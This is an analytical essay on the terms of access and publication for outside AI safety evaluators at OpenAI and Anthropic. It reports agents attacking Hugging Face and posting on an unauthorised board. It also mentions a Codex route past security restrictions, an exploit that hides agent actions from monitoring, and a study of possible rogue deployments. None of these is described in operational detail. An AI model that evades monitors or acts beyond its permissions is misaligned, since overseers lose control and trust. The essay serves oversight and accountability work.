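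OpenAI also has to approve the staff an evaluator sends, and it sets the conditions under which they work. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, worked under such conditions between 21 July and 11 August, when they attacked OpenAI's agent monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. Because OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise, they assessed it as it stood on and before 21 July, so their results were somewhat out of date by the time they finished. They did not verify OpenAI's later statement that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

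Scope can also grow after the work starts. Transluce may request more access during its assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce commits to reporting publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee. No one outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule a refusal, but public reporting should make the company more reluctant to refuse without good reason.

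Finally, the agreement sets an end date. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, which includes the year-end holidays, when many of the people it needs may be away. Apollo has four months. A deadline forces evaluators to set priorities, but a team that finds a promising lead in its last week has no time to follow it, and the developer can start a new and riskier training run as soon as the team leaves. Continuous assessments, which GovAI recommends, would solve both problems but require many more staff.

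The developer has an advantage in these negotiations. OpenAI negotiated with four organisations and knows all four contracts, while each evaluator may know only its own. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor, including very different amounts of time and access. Different questions do call for different terms, since a review of test quality needs fewer training records than a search for the cause of a behaviour. But the variation makes it hard for an evaluator or the public to tell whether a particular limit results from the question being studied or from the bargaining.

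### The November agreements compared

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table covers three of the four assessors, leaving out Goodfire, whose main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in one training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations |
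| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, with training checkpoints | Checkpoints sampled from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, including at least one internal model |
| Records | Relevant code, training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, flagged behaviour | Samples of attempts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records | Selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts, safety case documents |
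| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | Not among the access OpenAI lists for this assessment | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messaging | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | A first phase, tied to one run | Six weeks from early December |

Post-training is the later part of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Transluce is checking tests that OpenAI's own safety arguments partly rely on, and a good score on those tests is weak evidence of safety if they cannot detect deception.

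The three assessments complement one another fairly well. METR can look for any kind of misbehaviour, but only in one run. Apollo looks for a single kind of misbehaviour in training, testing and internal use, and Transluce examines whether OpenAI would have noticed it. All three could notice a model that learned to deceive its monitors during the largest run.

OpenAI did not claim to have met METR's benchmark, and described the scope as "less expansive" in its footnote. The main difference is breadth. METR had proposed a survey but got one run, and the announced tasks do not include the analysis of internal incidents that it wanted. OpenAI had "preliminarily agreed" to a further assessment of its monitoring, which it intended to be broader than the summer exercise, but the two sides had not settled the scope.

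Of the areas in GovAI's minimum, the agreements cover model alignment well. They address monitoring through Apollo's work on detection and, if the parties agree, METR's further assessment. None of the announced scopes is devoted to the remaining area, the security controls and permissions of internal agents. This omission is unfortunate because METR and Redwood had just found, in the summer exercise, a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write and run code, to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

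Under its pilot agreement with OpenAI, Transluce examines whether the company's tests are good, but not what the company does with the results. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. They have not finalised the details.

The public knows more about some of these terms than others. Apollo and Transluce published their own accounts, including conditions unflattering to OpenAI. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". METR's list of updates had no entry on its agreement as of 23 November, so the detailed description of METR's terms comes from OpenAI. METR may prefer to describe the conditions when it reports its results.

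### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers of access, with SecureBio in the lowest. Published tiers could make negotiation easier, because evaluators would know what others at their level receive and could argue for moving up, though Anthropic would still decide who does.

In the three-week exercise that METR reported in March 2026, its red-teamer found several new vulnerabilities in some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing internal agents. METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November.

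In the risk report reviews, METR examined arguments that Anthropic had chosen to make in its own report, much as Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI. This restricts the questions but leaves the evaluator free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, as METR did in its May review. METR's assessment at OpenAI starts instead from records, within which METR sets its own priorities, so METR could find a problem about which OpenAI has made no claim.

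### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called the details of METR's collaboration "extremely narrow" because they concern misaligned behaviour in only one large run. He also thought the four collaborations were reasonable in themselves, and good if OpenAI treats them as a step towards assessments with better scope and permissions. thezvi took a similar view and gave OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when it didn't have to choose any.

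Tomek Korbak, another of the three dismissed researchers, objected to the structure itself. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. In a post that NPR quoted, he wrote that embedded auditing can achieve its purpose only if auditors have the access of an employee and are not merely contracted for one task. On this view, a broader list of tasks would not be enough, because someone would still have decided in advance what auditors could examine. An auditor with an employee's access could notice something odd in one project and follow it into another without asking permission. All three researchers argued that the November structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

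Apollo Research holds that a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including all data, logs and documents that would help even if the developer were trying to hide unfavourable information. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation. If a model scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone who can see the training data can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. A model that only learned the right answers for the test could still resist shutdown elsewhere.

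Von Arx focused on access to people and messages, asking readers to imagine an "employee" who may discuss company information only with whitelisted colleagues and has no Slack. Internal messages are valuable to an investigator because employees write them without an outside reader in mind. An engineer might mention in passing that a monitor had been switched off for a week, which nobody would think to put in a safety case. The messages also contain much that an evaluator has no reason to read, such as customer matters, legal advice and colleagues' personal affairs. That is a good reason to exclude some channels, and perhaps to let evaluators search only those where teams discuss training, monitoring and incidents, but it does not justify excluding all of Slack from all three assessments.

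OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. The industry has not agreed on any, but the company had plenty of material to work from. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, was meant to inform emerging standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. GovAI and METR had made detailed proposals in the two months before the announcement. More importantly, OpenAI could have measured access against Altman's promise without an industry standard, by starting from what its researchers can open and listing the exceptions.

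OpenAI also replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list. This makes the restriction less severe, and if OpenAI approves nearly every request quickly, the restriction may hardly matter for ordinary technical questions. But being able to ask doesn't help an employee who wants to talk without the company's knowledge. The number of requests and refusals, and how long assessors wait, would show how the rule works in practice. Transluce has promised to report declined requests for access, which should provide some of this information.

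OpenAI's third reply was that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". The evidence is strongest for Transluce, whose planned second assessment has an approximate length, a season and a list of additional subjects. METR's further assessment depends on an agreement about scope, and Apollo regards its pilot as a first step towards broader rights. These are intentions that OpenAI can drop without breaching a contract, but they are specific enough for anyone to check in the spring of 2027 whether it has followed through.

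### Trade secrets and security

Frontier developers have good reasons to limit access. Training code and reward design can be very valuable to a competitor, and someone who has worked with them remembers much of what they saw. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry about evaluators' staff carrying proprietary information to rivals. Outside organisations are also targets for attackers. On 31 August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information, but a developer could still reasonably conclude that it should not store its most valuable files on an evaluator's computers.

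GovAI argues that embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the developer's premises, can provide deeper access under stronger security controls because the material never has to leave. The exercise of July and August supports this claim, at least for a small team. The two researchers used OpenAI's devices, took none of them home and had company staff with them. Despite these strict rules, they found a serious exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

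Security rules that stop information from leaving the building restrict oversight much less than rules that stop an evaluator from reading it. A developer can ban personal laptops, log every file opened and ban copying while still letting the evaluator read the files. Closing the files also protects secrets, but it removes the evidence. When a developer cites security as the reason for a limit, the test is whether a rule about devices or copying would have provided enough protection. Sometimes it would not, as with the weights of an unreleased model, which are so valuable that few employees may be able to handle them directly. An evaluator can do most of its work without the weights by querying the model. An evaluator with "employee-like" access also has no claim to more than an employee doing similar work would get.

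It is harder to judge whether a member of the developer's staff should accompany evaluators. An escort deters theft, and a knowledgeable one can save evaluators days of searching. But the escort also learns which files they open, what they suspect and whom they want to question, and employees are less likely to criticise a manager with a colleague in the room. The developer could supervise only work with the most sensitive material, allow private interviews, and log access to everything else so that it could still trace a leak.

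Another possible safeguard is to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Its effect depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. A rule for individuals would address most of the risk, since people take what they know with them. OpenAI's protocols already have a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a required wait before taking work that could create a conflict.

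A rule for whole organisations would be far more damaging. METR published its latest review of Anthropic's risk report on 5 November, eleven days before OpenAI announced its agreement with METR. If either company had insisted on exclusivity, METR would have had to give up one of the two. There are only a few dozen such organisations in the world, by Andrew Freedman's estimate, and fewer still have METR's experience. The public would also lose comparisons between companies. An evaluator that has tested the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI can recognise when one lacks a safeguard that the other considers routine, without revealing how either system works. A large evaluator could assign a separate team to each client, but that is difficult for an organisation with few specialists.

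### After mid-November

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. The limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Researchers at Nightingale also said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

This could mean that OpenAI cut Apollo's access after signing the agreement, or refer to the limits Apollo disclosed on 16 November. The second reading is more likely on present evidence. Apollo had announced that OpenAI would choose the interviewees, restrict the models and periods examined, and withhold some material, and those terms alone could prevent a definitive answer. Nightingale is Von Arx's group, and she had criticised the same terms in November. A cut after signing would be more serious,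 because it would mean that an evaluator cannot rely even on the access it has negotiated.

Apollo insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. It plans to list in its reports the questions it could not assess.

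## Who controls what evaluators publish

Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work is a right to publish, which evaluators negotiate separately from access. A developer can give an evaluator access to its training records and still decide what the evaluator publishes about them, so the public may learn almost nothing of what the evaluator knows.

### Five publication terms

The strictest term requires the developer's approval for the whole report. Suppose an evaluator does ten reviews, six reassuring and four critical, and the developer approves all the reassuring reports but only one of the critical ones. The public sees seven reports, about 86 percent of them reassuring, when the true share is 60 percent. Readers can still take a critical report seriously, since the developer could have blocked it. A reassuring report is much weaker evidence. If no report follows a review, people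 who know about the review have some reason for suspicion, but the evaluator may also have had to keep the review itself secret.

A slightly looser term lets the developer redact the report before publication and forbids the evaluator to disclose the redactions. All ten reports now come out, but three of the four critical findings may be missing. This can mislead people more than requiring the developer's approval to publish, because nobody notices a missing paragraph in a report that looks complete. Readers can believe what the report states, but they can't treat the absence of a problem as evidence that the evaluator found none. Developers that redact nothing are also harmed, because readers can't distinguish their reports from ones missing the main finding.

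If the evaluator may disclose redactions, readers at least know that a report is incomplete. They learn much more if the evaluator can also state whether its conclusions depend on the deleted material. A report missing only names and file paths is nearly as good as the original, but if the developer has removed the main evidence, readers must trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing that evidence. Readers cannot tell in either case whether the developer had a good reason for the redactions.

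An evaluator can help readers judge a developer's redactions if it has the right to dispute them publicly. Anthropic has allowed such scrutiny of reports it wrote itself. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model covertly undermines the work of the people using it. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. When METR (2026) reviewed the later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. If an evaluator has read a deleted passage and could have objected publicly, its silence is some evidence that it found the deletion acceptable, though weaker evidence if it fears losing access.

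When evaluators can publish freely, they alone decide what to include in a report. They may still withhold dangerous biological details or the names of employees who spoke to them, so the report may be incomplete, but any omissions reflect the evaluator's judgement rather than that of the company under review.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much evidence the public is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. Yet the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model. A company can leave evidence out of a document from the start, so that there is nothing to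 redact. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can still warn readers about its quality, as METR did when it wrote that the cited survey results revealed little about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

Most agreements combine several of these terms. For example, a developer may leave an evaluator free to publish its conclusions while keeping control of the evidence.

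### The talks of October 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both appeared to promise that evaluators could publish almost freely. Amodei said that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", meaning that the developer could not approve, change or block their reports. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

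Two people familiar with the subsequent negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. They said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current conversations with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard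 practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies don't really contradict the anonymous account. Anthropic denied that the description fitted all of its talks, so it may have fitted some. It also spoke of "current" conversations, so it may have changed its position between 5 and 8 October. OpenAI denied seeking approval of the full text but confirmed seeking another kind of control. If the anonymous sources are right, both companies began October asking for terms that were hard to reconcile with what they had said in September, and at least one then partly reversed its position.

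Anthropic's rule for new firms is easier to defend where it lets the company comment on a report than where it requires the company's approval. A firm that has never worked with a developer may well misread a monitoring log or mistake a test environment for a live system, and comments from the company's engineers can correct such errors before publication. This does not require a right of approval, because the company could send its comments and the evaluator could print any it rejected. Approval is useful to the developer mainly when the evaluator has understood the system and the company still objects, for instance because the report reveals a trade secret, and a narrower right to redact secrets would cover that case. The rule also applies the strictest terms to the evaluators whose reliability the public knows least about.

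How much an evaluator can publish depends heavily on how its contract defines confidential information. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish such information without the company's consent, a common clause in the technology industry. But almost everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is non-public, and if the contract treats all of it as confidential, the company has something close to approval over the whole report. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

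In September, evaluators issued their own minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Independent control of findings would rule out a developer's right to approve what evaluators publish, but the two sides could still dispute whether a number from an internal spreadsheet is a finding or a secret.

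A developer can also influence a report without using any formal power. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the two organisations also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said that the report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. Such feedback often improves a report, but it can also lead evaluators to make an awkward finding less prominent, and a statement about redactions would not reveal that change.

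### The Frontier Risk Report and its exit option

Early in 2026, METR tried an arrangement in which its conclusions were free but the evidence was controlled. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored its agents.

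METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR used the approved information to write a single public report, published in May. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval, so METR reasonably called the new terms a meaningful improvement.

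METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The four companies let METR publish this uncomfortable finding, which counts in favour of the arrangement. METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot learn from the report which one has the weakest monitoring.

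Any participant could leave the pilot without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and by then it could already have read METR's private report about it. Suppose five companies take part, and the one with by far the worst safeguards leaves after reading its report. METR could then publish an accurate account of the other four that makes the industry look safer than it is, and the public would not know that a fifth had joined. Nothing in the published report suggests that this happened, but under these terms the public would not have known if it had.

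There was a case for letting companies withdraw from a first attempt, since METR had no legal power to compel anyone and a company that cannot leave may never join. Keeping withdrawals secret is harder to defend. METR could have announced the participants at the start, so that a company could still withdraw its evidence but the public would notice its absence. METR might have lost a participant this way, but the public would have learned which companies were confident enough to accept the condition.

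METR gave a general assurance that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It noted a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. Disclosing redactions this way is a weaker check than it first appears, because readers depend on METR's opinion both for the conclusions and for whether the missing material matters. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

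### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research accepted stricter terms for their summer exercise at OpenAI, in which they found flaws in the monitoring of the company's internal agents. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, according to CNA, while the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave the company the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

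The difference in length between the two documents is easy to justify. A detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system would help an attacker, and a future model might encounter it in its training data. METR and Redwood were also using the pilot to test whether outsiders could work at this depth inside the company at all. They said they had not intended it to provide full public transparency about the system, as UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* relays from CNBC.

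These reasons do not apply to the ban on disclosing redactions. The sentence "OpenAI removed information that was important to our conclusions" would not help an attacker. A note beside a specific paragraph might occasionally reveal where a weakness lies, but a single statement about the whole summary would avoid this. Without such a statement, readers of the October summary cannot judge how seriously to take its gaps.

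METR and Redwood published the rule that evaluators could not mention redactions. This helps considerably, because people who know the rule will not read an omission as reassurance. Both organisations also said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI had told Reuters earlier in October that evaluators can disclose major redactions. The pilot dates from July, so it may have come before that practice or been an exception to it. METR's next report on OpenAI will be a better test of whether evaluators can disclose such redactions.

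One possible compromise comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI and its evaluators could agree on a similar delay, after which more of the 61 pages would become public unless OpenAI could explain why a repaired flaw was still dangerous to describe. Some passages would probably have to stay secret even then, because they reveal how the present system works.

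### Apollo and the attestation rule

Evaluators who work inside a company learn a lot informally. An engineer might mention over lunch that some test questions had ended up in the training data, or a researcher might explain what a badly named dataset column contains. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, such knowledge is handled through attestation, in which the developer confirms in a formal statement what the evaluator learned.

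Attestation clearly helps accuracy. The engineer at lunch may have misremembered, or may not know that a colleague later removed the questions. A formal statement makes the company check the facts and accept responsibility for them. It also gives readers better evidence than "an employee told us", and if it turns out to be false, OpenAI cannot blame an employee's casual remark.

But the procedure lets the developer help decide what counts as evidence. If OpenAI confirms what the engineer said, Apollo has a solid fact for its report. If OpenAI declines, or answers after the four-month pilot ends, Apollo may be unable to use the remark. Apollo's request also alerts the company that somebody has talked, and in a small team it may not be hard to work out who.

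How much harm this does depends mainly on whether Apollo's meta-transparency rights let it report a refusal. A statement such as "we asked OpenAI to attest to a fact relevant to the third claim, and it declined" would show readers where the evidence is thin without revealing the fact. Without that right, OpenAI could keep an inconvenient fact out of the report by doing nothing, and readers would see no redaction because Apollo would never have written the passage.

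### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

The most consequential redactions so far concern how much AI is speeding up AI development, which outsiders can hardly determine for themselves. If models substantially accelerate work on their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

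Anthropic provided most of what METR requested. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, measures of how efficiently the company's algorithms learn, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR wrote that Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive in a small number of cases, and that the interviews kept to an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics.

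METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on this scale before and after October 2025. The acceleration is the later rate divided by the earlier one, so 1.9 means that a year of recent work brought as much progress as 1.9 years at the old pace. The result varies a good deal with the method.

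| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure in its system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

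Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the system card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released. The most recent of these finished training only in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Access to the internal models therefore affected the answer, since someone with access only to released models could reasonably argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

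METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed that this share is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

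Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It then told readers that it had been free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

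METR's redaction statement appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that the table or other notes in the text account for every redaction important to its conclusions. Some deletions, including the detailed description of the data METR had received, were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Anthropic also removed an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR had reported finding no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the work. The removal leaves readers with less evidence for judging that conclusion.

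METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that the METR team also disagreed internally. Secrecy does more harm when the evidence is this ambiguous, because another expert might have read the same data and arrived at 1.4 or 2.5. If the evidence had been clear, any competent reader would probably have agreed with METR, and little would be lost by taking its word. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

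The published version is still informative. METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, but most of the project's staff changed their minds after seeing the internal data. The conclusion was inconvenient for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for slower progress, but the company did not stop METR from publishing it.

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about automated research in its August risk report. METR had read both the public and private versions and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate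 was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the overall speed-up did exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. This matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, the company appeared to have crossed it already. Readers who had only the public version could not have seen how close the company's own estimate was to two.

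### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the study appeared. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full, he wrote that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the company had decided not to share exactly what drives the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said that Anthropic was still assessing it.

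The claim of commercial sensitivity is plausible. The data METR saw included training efficiency, compute use and which staff members were credited with progress. A competitor could copy the first two and try to hire the people named. Evaluators also treat such material as sensitive. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, and at the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, but it is unclear whether this favoured disclosure, since evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators.

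Commercial sensitivity explains why Anthropic wants to keep a secret, but the public has no particular reason to share the company's interest in its profits. The public does have an interest in developers continuing to invite evaluators, and voluntary inspections would soon end if each one exposed a company's best methods. This is a good argument for redacting methods, but a weaker one for redacting the size of an effect. If the deleted pages were to give the yearly gain in the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and describe the change that produced it, a competitor could use the description directly. The figure would show the competitor only that such a gain is possible, though that might still help it choose what to work on. KSL reported that the redactions limited METR in communicating more detailed estimates of acceleration, so they covered at least some magnitudes as well as methods.

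McCandlish's second reason is an argument from information hazard, the danger that spreading true information causes harm. It deserves more weight than the commercial reason because the harm would fall on everyone. The argument holds only if other developers lack the information, can use it, and would become more dangerous as a result. OpenAI is building automated researchers and has probably discovered some of the same things. A company further behind could gain more. METR has also already published the general finding that AI assistance with research is probably the main cause and training compute is not. Anthropic therefore protected the detail, whose value to a competitor depends on how specific it is. Only Anthropic, METR and anyone else who has seen the deleted pages can judge that.

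Secrecy also harms safety, though McCandlish mentioned this only as a difficulty for people who want to check METR's work. If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, governments have less time to prepare than they thought, and they are more likely to act on evidence they can examine than on the opinion of one nonprofit. The deleted pages might have persuaded a doubtful legislator, or shown a critic that METR had overestimated the effect. Any developer with a lead can use the same argument whenever it wants to withhold something, and outsiders cannot test the argument because the company has hidden the evidence for it. The argument may still be right in Anthropic's case, but these problems are a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to apply it.

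The statement also doesn't separate the two reasons. The case for redacting a passage that would cost Anthropic money without speeding up anyone's AI development is much weaker than the case for redacting one that would let five companies train better models next month. Anthropic could mark each redaction with its reason, as governments often do when they release censored documents, without revealing anything of substance. It could add a date after which it would reconsider, since a method that gives a lead in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. It could also let METR state publicly whether it agreed with the redactions, as it did in March for the sabotage report. In its statement on the November study, METR describes a right to disclose redactions and their importance and quotes Anthropic's reason for them, but it doesn't say whether that reason was sufficient, and readers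 can infer little from the omission.

Confidential review by a second body would go further. That body would read all 100 pages and the underlying data under the same security rules as METR, then publish only whether it agreed with the estimates and whether the redactions were necessary. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR raised the general idea in 2025, suggesting that companies could share sensitive information about risk with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. thezvi accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

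Such a review would largely meet both of McCandlish's concerns, because it would not give competitors a roadmap. Each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each had a 1 percent chance of leaking, five more readers would add a risk of about 5 percent, whereas publication makes disclosure certain. Anthropic already accepted this kind of risk when it gave METR access. A small team of specialists would be safer than a congressional committee, but a committee, unlike a voluntary reviewer, could demand the material that Anthropic withheld from METR.

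A second review would help most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is here. If another group analysed the data without first seeing METR's estimate and also arrived at about two, readers would have good reason to think the figure did not depend on METR's judgement. If the group arrived at 1.3, readers would learn how much room for interpretation the deleted pages leave. Both reviewers could still make the same mistake, since both would depend on data that Anthropic had selected. Anthropic alone should not choose the second reviewer.

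METR's review of the August risk report is a modest example of the same approach. METR compared the private report with its public version and told the public that the difference mattered, without revealing any method a competitor could copy. Anthropic has already allowed this for its own reports, and neither of McCandlish's reasons is an argument against letting another outside reader do the same for METR's reports.

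## Staff, time, money and the choice of evaluator

A second reviewer of METR's reports would need staff who understand the data and enough time to go through it, and evaluators are short of both. Even if an agreement gives evaluators access to every file a company has, they can achieve little if only three people have a week to read them. The best-documented example of this problem is the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

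### Eighteen person-days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, at most 18 person-days in total. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised message board, or about 3,900 for each person-day. Someone working ten hours a day would have had about nine seconds for each one.

The volume of the transcripts was a bigger problem. Each one records a single agent's actions and reasoning, and OpenAI eventually supplied about 1,300. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. A token, the word fragment that a model reads and writes, is roughly three quarters of an English word, so someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million. In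 18 ten-hour days the three researchers could have read about 3.6 million tokens, perhaps the length of a single transcript.

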